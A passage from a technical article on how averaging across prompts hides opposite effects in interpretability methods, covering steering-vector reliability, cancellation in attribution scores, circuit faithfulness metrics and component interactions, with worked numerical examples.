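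A check that needs fewer runs is to rerun only the prompts that looked harmed. In the uniform case, these prompts will gain an average of 0.2 in the new runs, as any others would, because their earlier losses were due to chance. In the split case, the losses will reappear in full. In the mixed case, the average change will be close to zero, because about a fifth of these prompts really improved. The researcher must exclude the original runs from this average, because selecting the prompts by their losses biased those runs downwards.

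It also helps to compare two batches of runs from the unchanged model. Any cases that seem to move the wrong way between them are noise, so their share is a baseline for the comparison with the changed model.

### Steering vectors and individual questions

The best-documented case of effects cancelling out across prompts involves steering vectors. Early studies of steering mostly reported average effects. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin et al., 2024) was the first study to analyse how the effect varied between inputs. It used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's personality, opinions and goals, most of them written by a language model. One question asks whether the model would say, "I can maximize my goals better by being secretive and working unobserved", with Yes and No as options A and B.

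For each set, they computed a steering vector from 40% of the questions. They appended the answer that shows the behaviour to each question, then the answer that doesn't, and averaged the differences in activations. On separate test questions, they added the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. A question's steerability is the slope of the line that best fits these seven points. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour on that question.

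Every set contained questions with negative slopes, and in several sets almost half the questions had negative slopes. The slopes mostly formed a single cluster in sets with a high typical slope, such as one about whether the model would accept a change to its goals. In sets with a low typical slope, they often formed two clusters, sometimes with one below zero. A set about preferring small immediate rewards had this pattern, so its average described neither cluster well.

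The answer format explained part of the split. Tan and colleagues had randomised which option showed the behaviour, so the vector should not simply have meant "choose B". Yet models were still easier to steer towards the desired answer when it had one letter rather than the other, though the easier letter differed between sets. They were also usually easier to steer towards Yes than No.

Suppose a vector adds 0.5 to the logit difference because of the behaviour, adds another 1.5 if the desired answer is B, and subtracts 1.5 if it is A. In a balanced test set, the effect is +2 on half the questions and −1 on the other half. The preference for B cancels out in the average, which is +0.5, but the vector still moves half the questions the wrong way. Splitting the results by answer letter would reveal the problem. In the real data, answer format accounted for a large part of the variation in some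 sets, but in others most of the variation remained unexplained.

The same sets tended to be hard to steer in both models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B (rank correlation 0.77). Tan and colleagues also tested the vectors after adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Sets that were easy to steer without these instructions were generally easy to steer with them (rank correlation 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen). These correlations use each set's average, so they don't show whether the same questions moved the wrong way each time.

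Both models are now old and small, and the study used only multiple-choice questions. The share of negative slopes alone also doesn't measure how much damage steering does, because a slope just below zero counts the same as a steep one. But sampling noise can't explain the negative slopes, because the logits involve no sampling.

### Geometric predictors of unreliable steering

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) later looked for ways to recognise an unreliable vector before using it. The study returned to Llama 2 7B and 36 of the question sets, and measured the change in logit difference on each of 500 test questions at a single steering strength. The logit difference moved the wrong way on about a third of all questions, and the share in individual sets ranged from 3% to 50%. A vector unrelated to the behaviour would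 move it the wrong way on about half the questions, so a share of 50% suggests that the vector has captured little of the behaviour.

They first tested whether better training prompts would help. They computed vectors from seven kinds of prompt, which differed in whether they included an answer, an instruction or five worked examples. All seven gave a positive effect on average and none was clearly best, but with each of them many questions still moved in the wrong direction. The vectors often pointed in quite different directions. Cosine similarity between vectors from different kinds of prompt ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

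Reliability depended more on the geometry of the activations. One predictor was directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the individual activation differences used to compute it. When the differences pointed in similar directions, the vector had a larger average effect and had the opposite of the intended effect on fewer questions.

Low agreement is a sign of cancellation, because a steering vector averages activation differences and their opposing parts offset each other. If every difference has length 1, the length of their average equals its average cosine similarity with them, so an agreement of 0.3 means that 70% of the length has cancelled. Real differences vary in length, but Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found the same pattern in sets that steered poorly, where the individual differences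 were long compared with the steering vector.

The other predictor was how well the vector separates activations for answers that show the behaviour from activations for answers that don't. Braun and colleagues projected both groups onto the line through their means and calculated the discriminability index,

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √[(σ₊² + σ₋²)/2],

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the groups' means on that line and σ₊² and σ₋² are their variances. If both groups are normally distributed with equal variance, a d′ of 1 means that a random activation from the positive group lies further along the line than a random one from the negative group 76% of the time. With a d′ of 3, this rises to 98%. Sets with a higher d′ had larger effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way.

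The thesis concludes that adding one fixed vector is too simple an intervention for behaviours that the model doesn't represent along a single direction. The results fit this explanation, but they are correlations across 36 sets in one model. They help a researcher decide which behaviours to steer, but they don't identify which questions steering will backfire on.

*Look Before You Steer* (2026) applies a similar idea to features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split a model's activations into many separate, rarely active parts. It tests whether the crowding of similar features around a given one predicts how easily that feature steers the model. In the condition with the strongest signal, a 9-billion-parameter model, the correlation had a magnitude of 0.49. That accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in steerability, so researchers would still have to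 test each feature.

### Failures across models

Opposite effects can also cancel between models. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested three steering methods on far more models than the original studies had used. One method, DoLa, aims to make answers more factual by favouring tokens whose probability grows between an earlier layer and the last. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, DoLa raised the accuracy of the original Llama 7B from 26% to 32% and that of Pythia 6.9B from 23% to 26%. It lowered the accuracy of three other models by two to five points and left five unchanged. Average accuracy across all ten models fell from 32.2% to 32.1%. A reader who saw only this average might think that DoLa does nothing. The original study tested only the first Llama family, so its readers might expect DoLa to work generally.

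The other two methods try to replace worked examples in a prompt. A function vector, for instance, is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts that demonstrate a task, such as naming a country's capital. Adding it to the model's activations should make the model perform the task without examples. Da Silva and colleagues tested this on 11 tasks and up to 36 models from 14 families, and compared each model's accuracy with its accuracy when given five examples.

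| Share of five-example accuracy reached | Function vectors, default settings | Function vectors, tuned | Task vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| At least 75% | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| At least 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| At least 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

Each entry is the percentage of model-task combinations that reached the level. Task vectors, the third method, copy a whole layer's activation from a prompt with examples instead of adding up the outputs of attention heads. Even the tuned figures are optimistic, because the researchers took the best result over many layers, strengths and numbers of heads, and the function-vector tests used only 50 word pairs per task. The table shows how results vary between models and tasks, but not how many individual prompts moved the wrong way.

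### Directions that detect a concept but suppress it

A vector that separates its examples well is not always safe to use, though Braun and colleagues' results might suggest it is. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) computed a direction for each of many attention heads by subtracting the head's average output on examples without a concept from its average output on examples with it. For some heads, the direction identified the concept very well, but adding it made the model express the concept less.

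One such direction, in Qwen 2.5 14B, was for wealth-seeking. A random wealth-seeking example scored higher along it than a random contrasting example 97% of the time. But the more of the direction the researchers added, the less wealth-seeking the model's answers became. In each of three models, they found inverted directions for all five concepts they tried, including truthfulness and refusal.

The researchers searched for inverted directions and kept the three strongest for each combination of model and concept, so their 45 examples don't show how common the problem is. They also defined inversion by the average score over many questions. An inverted direction may therefore still move the score the intended way on some questions, just as an ordinary vector moves it the wrong way on some.

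If a vector moves nearly every question the wrong way, subtracting it instead of adding it solves the problem. But if it moves 40% of questions the wrong way, subtracting it would move the other 60% the wrong way.

Inverted directions can also cancel the effect of other heads. Inference-Time Intervention, a widely used method, selects the heads that best detect a concept and adds all their directions at once, so any inverted ones work against the rest. Torop and colleagues devised a test for inverted directions that doesn't require generating text. They add one head's direction, and if later heads that also detect the concept respond as though it had become weaker, the direction is probably inverted. The test correctly classified 82% of 90 selected directions, half of which were inverted.

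They then used the test to decide which directions to subtract. With answers scored by a language model, this improved on the original method in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%. All three exceptions involved Qwen. In one, they tried to make Qwen more truthful, and the original method scored 0.91 out of 1 while the corrected one scored 0.86. The 27 improvements suggest that some disappointing averages in earlier studies came from heads pushing in opposite directions.

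### Attribution scores across token positions

Cancellation also affects the scores that researchers use to find circuits. Automatic methods treat the network as a graph in which an edge carries one component's output to a later component. Patching every edge separately would take too long, so researchers often estimate the effects with a method called edge attribution patching. The score of an edge is approximately

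(z* − z) · ∇M.

Here z is the earlier component's output on the original prompt, z* is its output on an altered prompt, and ∇M is the gradient of the outcome M with respect to the later component's input. The gradient measures how much M changes when that input changes slightly. M is often the logit difference between a right and a wrong answer.

The calculation gives a separate score for every token position in every prompt. To rank the edges, researchers usually add the scores over positions and prompts, so positive and negative scores can cancel. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that the sum of many small scores can exceed a single large score. Three invented edges show both distortions.

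| Scores on one prompt | Signed sum | Sum of absolute values | Largest absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge A: +100 at one position, −98 at another | 2 | 198 | 100 |
| Edge B: +60 at one position | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Edge C: +8 at each of ten positions | 80 | 80 | 8 |

The signed sum ranks A last, although A has the largest effect at a single position. Adding absolute values puts A first but still ranks C above B, whose one effect is much larger than any of C's. Ranking by the largest absolute value gives the order A, B, C.

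Haklay and colleagues measured how much these choices matter in GPT-2 small, on sentences like the one about John, Mary and the milk. To isolate cancellation across positions, they added the signed scores within each prompt, took the absolute value of each prompt's total, and summed these across prompts. They compared this ranking with one that took absolute values at every position. As a control for noise, they applied the same method to three subsets of the data and compared the rankings. They ran a similar comparison and control for taking the largest absolute value at any position.

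| Top edges compared | Signed or absolute values within a prompt | Control | Largest or total absolute value | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

Each entry is the percentage of top edges that appear in one ranking but not the other. Changing the method replaced about 17% of the top 1% of edges, while changing the data replaced about 4%, so noise alone can't explain the difference. Both rankings in the first comparison take absolute values before adding up the prompts, so none of the 17.1% comes from cancellation between prompts. Haklay and colleagues credit Kramár and colleagues with pointing out that kind of cancellation in 2024.

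To solve this, they score each edge separately at each position, including edges that carry information from one position to an attention head at another. They tested this on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where the model should continue with a number above 41. The resulting circuits matched the full model about as closely as circuits that ignored position, but with far fewer edges. That closeness is also an average over prompts, which has its own problems.

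Scoring by position is simple when every sentence has the same structure. Otherwise, the fifth token may be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. Haklay and colleagues therefore divide each sentence into labelled spans, such as the subject, and treat "war" and "Black Plague" as the same position. A language model can write and apply the labels, and the resulting circuits performed about as well as those from human labels. But the method still adds signed scores within each span and averages them over prompts, so it removes cancellation only between spans.

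### A case with little cancellation

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found much less cancellation in another setting. They studied five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters) on a copying task. A prompt contains tokens such as A B C D and later repeats A B C, and the model should continue with D. They scored each edge at each position, then compared the signed sums over positions with the sums of absolute values. The signed sums retained 87–93% of the absolute total, so 7–13% cancelled. Half of that, about 3.5–6.5% of the total, came from scores whose sign was opposite to their edge's sum.

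The task limits how much the scores can cancel. The original and altered prompts are identical until the repeated sequence begins, so the 17 positions before it have scores of exactly zero, and 64–74% of the total is at the position where the model predicts the next token. Even so, 52–72% of the total would have cancelled if every score elsewhere had the opposite sign to the score at that position. The scores elsewhere must therefore mostly have had the same sign.

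Summing signed scores also had little effect on the study's main test of whether models process rare and common tokens differently. The cosine similarity between edge scores for different token groups was 0.948–0.987 with signed scores summed over positions and 0.949–0.982 with positions kept separate.

The two studies don't contradict each other. Haklay and colleagues counted changes among the top-ranked edges, while Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the proportion of the total score that cancelled. A small amount of cancellation can reorder edges whose scores are close, and a large amount can leave the ranking intact if it affects all edges equally. The studies also used different models and tasks. Researchers who add signed scores already have the data they need to calculate the cancelled fraction for their own task.

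### What absolute values lose

Taking absolute values prevents cancellation, but sometimes the effects really do cancel. Within a single prompt, edge A's effects of +100 and −98 act on the same output, so patching the edge at both positions would change that output by about 2, as far as the gradient approximation holds. The signed sum is therefore the right measure of the effect of patching the edge everywhere in the prompt. A circuit that has to keep or drop an edge at all positions may lose little by dropping A. But a gain on one prompt never offsets a loss on another for the user who receives the worse answer.

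Absolute values also hide whether a component helps or hinders. Two attention heads in GPT-2 small push the model away from the right name, and a ranking by absolute score would place them next to heads that push towards it. Absolute scores also do not add up to the total change in the output, and even signed scores may not when components interact or can stand in for one another.

Ranking edges by average absolute score can also put a noisy edge above one with a consistent effect. Suppose one edge's score varies around zero from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 1. Over 1,000 prompts, its signed average will usually be within about 0.06 of zero, but its average absolute value will be about 0.80 if the scores follow a normal distribution. Another edge that scores exactly 0.5 on every prompt averages 0.5 by either method, so the absolute ranking puts it below the noisy edge. More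 prompts won't correct this, because absolute values can't cancel out.

Researchers can report both the signed sum, S, and the sum of absolute values, T. Readers can then calculate the total of the positive scores, (T + S)/2, and the total of the negative ones, −(T − S)/2. For edge A, where S is 2 and T is 198, these totals are +100 and −98.

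## Average faithfulness scores for circuits

Attribution scores suggest which edges belong in a circuit. Researchers then measure the circuit's faithfulness, usually as the share of the full model's logit difference that it recovers with the rest of the network ablated. Let Mᵢ be the logit difference between the right and the wrong answer on prompt i in the full model, and Cᵢ the same difference in the circuit. The share recovered on that prompt is Cᵢ/Mᵢ. To get one score for n prompts, a researcher can average before or after dividing:

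ratio of averages = Σ Cᵢ / Σ Mᵢ

average of ratios = (1/n) Σ (Cᵢ / Mᵢ)

The two scores can be far apart, even with only two prompts.

| | Full model | Circuit | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 4 | 3.6 | 90% |
| Second prompt | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1,000% |
| Average | 2.05 | 2.3 | 112% or 545% |

The ratio of averages is 112% and the average of ratios is 545%. A reader can't tell from either figure that the circuit falls slightly short on one prompt and overshoots tenfold on the other.

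Like the overall risk ratio, the ratio of averages is a weighted average of the per-prompt ratios. The weights are proportional to Mᵢ, so the first prompt gets 98% of the weight. If the model prefers the wrong answer on some prompts, Mᵢ and the weight are negative for those prompts, and the ratio of averages can fall outside the range of the per-prompt ratios. For example, if the model scored 4 and −1 on two prompts and the circuit scored 3.6 and 1, the per-prompt ratios would be 90% and −100%, but the ratio of averages would be 153%.

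The average of ratios exceeds the ratio of averages by exactly −Cov(Cᵢ/Mᵢ, Mᵢ) divided by the average of Mᵢ. The average of ratios is therefore higher whenever the circuit tends to recover a larger share of the model's preference on prompts where that preference is weak.

Many studies first subtract a baseline B, the logit difference that remains when the whole network is ablated, and report (C − B)/(M − B). If B were 2 on the first prompt, the circuit would recover 80% instead of 90%. The denominator, M − B, is the full model's effect relative to the baseline, and it can be close to zero even if M is large.

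Both orders of averaging appear in published work. *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of how language models do arithmetic and check their results, averages the per-prompt ratios. Its search adds edges 20 at a time until the average lies between 99% and 101%. A circuit that recovered 10% on half of the prompts and 190% on the other half would meet that criterion. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, criticises the ad hoc definitions of faithfulness that researchers often use. It uses two scores. One rewards circuits for performing well, and the other penalises any distance from 100%, so that a circuit that outperforms the model no longer counts as faithful to it. Both scores combine results across circuit sizes and don't show the spread across prompts.

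### The GPT-2 circuit and its 87%

The best-known faithfulness score comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about John, Mary and the milk, where the right name is the indirect object, and found a circuit of 26 attention heads. In the full model, the right name's logit is on average 3.56 higher than the other name's. The circuit's average differs from this by 0.46, or 13%, so they reported that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

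This is a ratio of averages, so errors on different prompts can cancel. A circuit that was 3 logits too high on half the prompts and 3 too low on the rest would score 100%. Wang and colleagues warned that faithfulness alone was not enough. They tested a simpler circuit that left out several groups of heads, and its average was within 0.1 logits of the full model's. They exposed its flaws by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and comparing what remained. When they searched for the most damaging sets of heads to remove, their own circuit also did badly, with gaps of up to 3.09 logits.

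Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the circuit and found that its score depended heavily on how they measured it. Averaging the per-prompt ratios gave substantially higher scores than the original method of taking the ratio of the averages. Overwriting activations with those from a single altered prompt, instead of an average over many, lowered the score. Ablating individual edges instead of whole heads raised it, and when the edges were chosen separately at each token position, the median score was well above 100%. Miller and colleagues think this last version best represents the original hypothesis. Bayat Makou and colleagues found a difference in the other direction when they studied copying in Pythia models. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when they kept all the outgoing connections of each selected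 component than when they kept only the selected edges.

The scores also varied widely between prompts under each method. The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the prompts, was up to 50 percentage points wide, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts. They suspect that when a circuit's scores are this spread out, its average is good partly because very high and very low scores cancel out, and they recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

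A circuit can score in the tens of thousands of percent on a prompt where the full model's logit difference is close to zero. If the logit difference between the right and wrong names is 4 for the circuit and 0.02 for the model, the circuit recovers 20,000% of the model's difference. One such prompt in a thousand adds about 20 percentage points to the average of the ratios, but only about 0.1 percentage points to the ratio of the averages if the model's mean difference is 3.56.

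### Are the extreme scores harmless?

Wu and colleagues argue that the variation between prompts is largely benign. To test whether it arises because a circuit chosen for its average performance fits some prompts better than others, they found a separate circuit for each prompt, and the scores still fluctuated. On one prompt about verb agreement, a circuit of 31 edges had an error equal to 27% of the model's effect, but larger circuits for the same prompt had errors of up to about 80 times the effect. *Query Circuits* (2025), which also looks for circuits that explain single answers, proposes a different score because the usual one was so unstable on individual prompts.

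To reduce this noise, Wu and colleagues gave each circuit the worst score found at its size or any larger size. They then compared these scores with the size of the full model's effect on each prompt. Errors divided by the effect were largest where the effect was close to zero, while undivided errors tended to be smallest there and grew with the effect. The same trends appeared on three tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. The extreme scores therefore come mainly from dividing by a number close to zero, not from very large differences between the circuit's output and the model's.

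Near-zero denominators explain the outliers well, but the rest of the spread less well. GPT-2 small prefers the right name on 99.3% of these sentences, by 3.56 logits on average, so such denominators are probably too rare to account for an interquartile range of 50 points, which outliers don't affect. Because errors before division grow with the effect, the circuit's largest absolute errors tend to be on prompts where the model's behaviour is strongest.

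Division only partly explains the scores, even for prompts with small effects. Wu and colleagues found that on prompts where the model's effect is weaker, its most important edges contribute much less, while its minor edges contribute nearly as much. A circuit with a fixed number of edges therefore leaves out a larger share of what produces the answer on those prompts, although the missing part is small in logits.

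A small error can also matter most when the model is nearly undecided. In the two-prompt example, the circuit is off by 0.4 logits on the first prompt and 0.9 on the second. If the model had to choose between the two answers, the first error would change the probability of the right one from 98% to 97%, and the second would change it from 52% to 73%. The score of 1,000% exaggerates the second error, but that error still matters more than the first.

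Wu and colleagues recommend that overall scores be more lenient towards prompts with small effects. The ratio of averages does this by giving those prompts less weight, but it lets errors on different prompts cancel. Dividing the total absolute error by the total absolute effect, Σ|Cᵢ − Mᵢ| / Σ|Mᵢ|, also gives those prompts less weight and keeps errors from cancelling. In the example, this gives 1.3/4.1, an error of 32%, whereas a score of 112% looks like an error of only 12%.

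### Errors without a denominator

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, avoid ratios by defining faithfulness as a difference computed on each prompt and then averaged, such as the absolute difference between the circuit's score and the model's. They also test whether the circuit and the model are equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt. Two circuits built by hand into small networks passed this test, but all four circuits that researchers had found in trained models failed, including the one for indirect objects. However, the test ignores the size of the errors. It would fail a circuit that was 0.01 logits too low on every prompt and pass one that was 3 logits too high or too low with equal probability.

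uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the prompts on which circuits do worst. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to every possible next token and is zero if they are identical. For each task, they combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 altered prompts that supplied the replacement activations, making a million pairs.

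| Task | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Completing documentation for code | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Choosing a later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

A small denominator cannot inflate these figures, but they still vary widely. The worst prompts for the indirect-object circuit often involved a kiss or a necklace, which suggests that parts of the model outside the circuit respond to romantic objects. The year circuit was more robust, and its most likely answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

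These figures aren't directly comparable with the 87%. The divergence covers the whole vocabulary, so a circuit can score badly on it while still preferring the right name to the wrong one. The altered prompts also changed the objects and places, not just the names, which made the test harsher than the original. In seven of the ten worst cases for the documentation task, the same altered prompt had shifted the circuit's predictions towards a word from that prompt.

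### Agreement on the model's mistakes

A circuit is supposed to explain what the model does, including its mistakes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, checked how often circuits give the same answer as the model, separately for prompts the model gets right and those it gets wrong. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 indirect-object sentences. The table shows four circuits, each run with mean ablation. The first is Wang and colleagues' circuit, and automatic methods found the other three.

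| Circuit | Faithfulness | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand, 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 edges | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The hand-found circuit has a faithfulness of 0.956 but reproduces fewer than one in six of the model's errors. In the other cases the circuit chooses the right name, since there are only two to choose from. This is hard to detect from an average over all prompts, because the model errs on less than 1% of them. A rule that always chose the right name would agree with the model on 99.1% of prompts and reproduce none of its errors.

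These results also bear on the dispute over small denominators. Models often make errors by margins so narrow that a slight difference between circuit and model can change the answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the errors with correct answers that the model had chosen by similar margins. The gap shrank in several tests with multiple-choice science questions, but it persisted for every circuit on the indirect-object task, so near-ties don't fully explain why the circuits fail to reproduce the model's errors.

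The rarity of errors doesn't fully explain why circuits reproduce them less well than correct answers. In one set of science questions, 38% of the examples used to find the circuit were errors, yet a circuit with 1% of the edges reproduced 80.3% of the model's right answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones. On the indirect-object task, giving errors half the weight in the ACDC search raised the circuit's agreement with the model on errors from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

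Zhang and colleagues got better results with a more targeted change. They searched for heads missing from the hand-found circuit and restored them at 63 combinations of head and token position. On 26,000 new sentences, agreement on the model's 225 errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on its correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Adding similar numbers of heads at random raised error agreement to at most 41.3%. Overall agreement barely reflected the improvement on errors. It rose by only 31 sentences, or about 0.1 percentage points, because the larger circuit reproduced 137 more errors but 106 fewer correct answers.

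Many of the recovered errors depended on the object in the sentence. The researchers replaced what the restored heads read from the object with what those heads would have read from the word "snack", and the circuit switched to the right name on 107 of the 137 sentences. Like the failures involving kisses and necklaces, this suggests that the original circuit leaves out an effect of the object on the choice of name. The researchers studied only one circuit in this detail, and reproducing an error doesn't prove that a circuit produces it the way the model does.

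### Different phrasings, different circuits

Test sets for circuits usually contain several templates, and the faithfulness score is an average over all of them. Wang and colleagues tested their circuit on 15 templates, with the correct name either first or second in the opening clause. Miller and colleagues found that this circuit was consistently more faithful when the correct name came second.

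Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clusters, one for each order of the names. In Pythia-160M, they formed more clusters, which were smaller and followed the wording of the sentence. Both GPT-2 clusters used attention head 9.9 to copy the right name, but the signals it received from other heads were very different in each cluster. Four heads marked the right name as the second item in a pair if it came second, while the circuit relied on more general cues about sentence structure if it came first. These descriptions of the signals are tentative because a language model wrote and judged them.

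Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 verb-agreement prompts in GPT-2 small and measured how much the circuits overlap. They used the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either, so two circuits of 100 edges that share 50 have an overlap of 0.33. The prompt templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits in the same group and almost none between groups. In one case, they tried to use a circuit from one prompt to push the model towards plural verbs on another prompt, but it pushed the model towards singular verbs instead.

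If templates use different circuits, a pooled circuit may not describe any prompt. Suppose half of the prompts use one set of 50 edges and the other half use a different 50. A search that keeps 100 edges can return both sets, and the result will be faithful on every prompt even though each prompt uses only half of it. A search that keeps 50 may return the strongest 25 from each set and describe neither group of prompts. Averaging attribution scores also favors common mechanisms over rare ones. An edge that scores 10 on a tenth of the prompts and 0 on the rest averages 1, so it ranks below an edge that scores 2 on all of them.

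However, low overlap doesn't prove that a model uses different mechanisms. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the term "strong circuit non-uniqueness" for cases where a model has two faithful circuits for the same task that overlap little. Repeated searches on one task can also find different circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports average overlaps between 0.64 and 0.89 for such searches. In Wu and colleagues' data, the high overlap within each group makes search noise an unlikely explanation for the split. But if a model has several interchangeable routes to the same answer, the template could still determine which route the search finds.

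Bayat Makou and colleagues found this kind of interchangeability in 75 circuits they extracted from the Pythia models, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits had different edges, but edges found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most circuits recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests found separate mechanisms. However, changing token frequency is a milder change than rephrasing a sentence, and the study didn't look for differences at individual token positions.

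The answer may also depend on how finely one divides the network. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits across six tasks and five models. Circuits made of attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks were very consistent within a task, but removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy about as much as removing the task's own. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their task but much less consistent within it. Franco and colleagues' result fits this pattern, since a head used for both name orders receives different signals in each.

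### Testing circuits on each other's prompts

A stronger test than overlap is whether a circuit found on one version of a task remains faithful on another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ran this test on GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They created 32 versions of four tasks by changing the sentence structure, difficulty or subject matter, and compared 136 pairs. They counted a transfer as a failure only if faithfulness fell by more than sampling noise could produce.

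| Result | Pairs | Median overlap of edges |
|---|---|---|
| Both circuits transfer | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one transfers | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither transfers | 7 | 0.45 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions. One task lists the contents of several boxes, then asks which object is in a given box. In Qwen, the circuit found on questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The seven pairs with no transfer are the strongest evidence for separate mechanisms. One-way transfer is harder to interpret because one mechanism may contain the other. Overlap was almost the same for pairs that transferred both ways and those that transferred only one way, so it would have been a poor guide on its own.

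Rai and colleagues also showed that a high pooled score can't rule out a mixture. They combined equal numbers of addition problems and box questions and searched for a single circuit in Llama. The circuit they found had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on box questions, compared with 0.92 and 0.60 for the circuits found on each task alone. Yet the addition circuit scored −0.17 on box questions, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither.

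Their remedy is to group the prompts before searching for circuits. They compute attribution scores for each prompt, cluster prompts with similar important edges, and find one circuit per cluster. When they mixed different tasks, every cluster contained prompts from only one task. For the seven pairs with no transfer, between 87% and 100% of prompts fell into clusters dominated by one version, compared with 50% for random groups. The resulting circuits were clearly specialised in four of the seven pairs, while circuits from random groups were clearly specialised in two of the seven.

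The method was less useful for subtler differences. On the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently better separated than random groups. Within a single task, Rai and colleagues also had to set the number of clusters themselves, because the automatic rule produced too many. The clusters depend on the same attribution scores used to select the edges, so they treat the clusters as hypotheses and test each circuit on prompts from the other clusters.

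## Effects of components that do not add up

Even on a single prompt, a component's effect depends on which other components are working, so grouping similar prompts doesn't give each component a fixed effect. Suppose two attention heads in a network each produce a logit difference of 4 alone, and also 4 together. Ablating one head leaves the logit difference unchanged, but ablating both removes all 4. In a second network, the heads work only as a pair, so ablating either one removes all 4.

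| | Either head suffices | Only the pair works |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference with both heads | 4 | 4 |
| Logit difference with one head | 4 | 0 |
| Logit difference with neither head | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of the two single effects | 0 | 8 |
| Joint effect | 4 | 4 |

The interaction between the heads, which is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects, is +4 in the first network and −4 in the second. Averaging over prompts can hide this interaction completely. If a model behaves like the first network on half of its prompts and like the second on the rest, each head has an average effect of 2. These averages add up to the joint effect of 4, so the heads look independent although they interact strongly on every prompt.

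The result also depends on the direction of the patch. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish noising, which inserts activations from an altered prompt into a run on the original, from denoising, which inserts original activations into a run on the altered prompt. In the first network, noising one head has no effect, while denoising one restores the full 4. In the second, noising one head removes the full 4, while denoising one has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda compare the first network to an OR gate and the second to an AND gate.

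### The natural indirect effect

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the gap between noising and denoising is an interaction effect. They use causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Here the treatment is the choice of prompt, and the intermediate variable is one component's output. The calculation requires the logit difference Y from four runs.

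| | Component's output from the original prompt | Component's output from the altered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the network on the original prompt | Y₁₁ | Y₁₀ |
| Rest of the network on the altered prompt | Y₀₁ | Y₀₀ |

Noising measures Y₁₁ − Y₁₀, which the paper calls the natural indirect effect (NIE). Denoising measures Y₀₁ − Y₀₀, the pure indirect effect (PIE). Both swap the same two outputs of the component, but the rest of the network is processing a different prompt. Subtracting one from the other gives

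NIE − PIE = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀ = INT,

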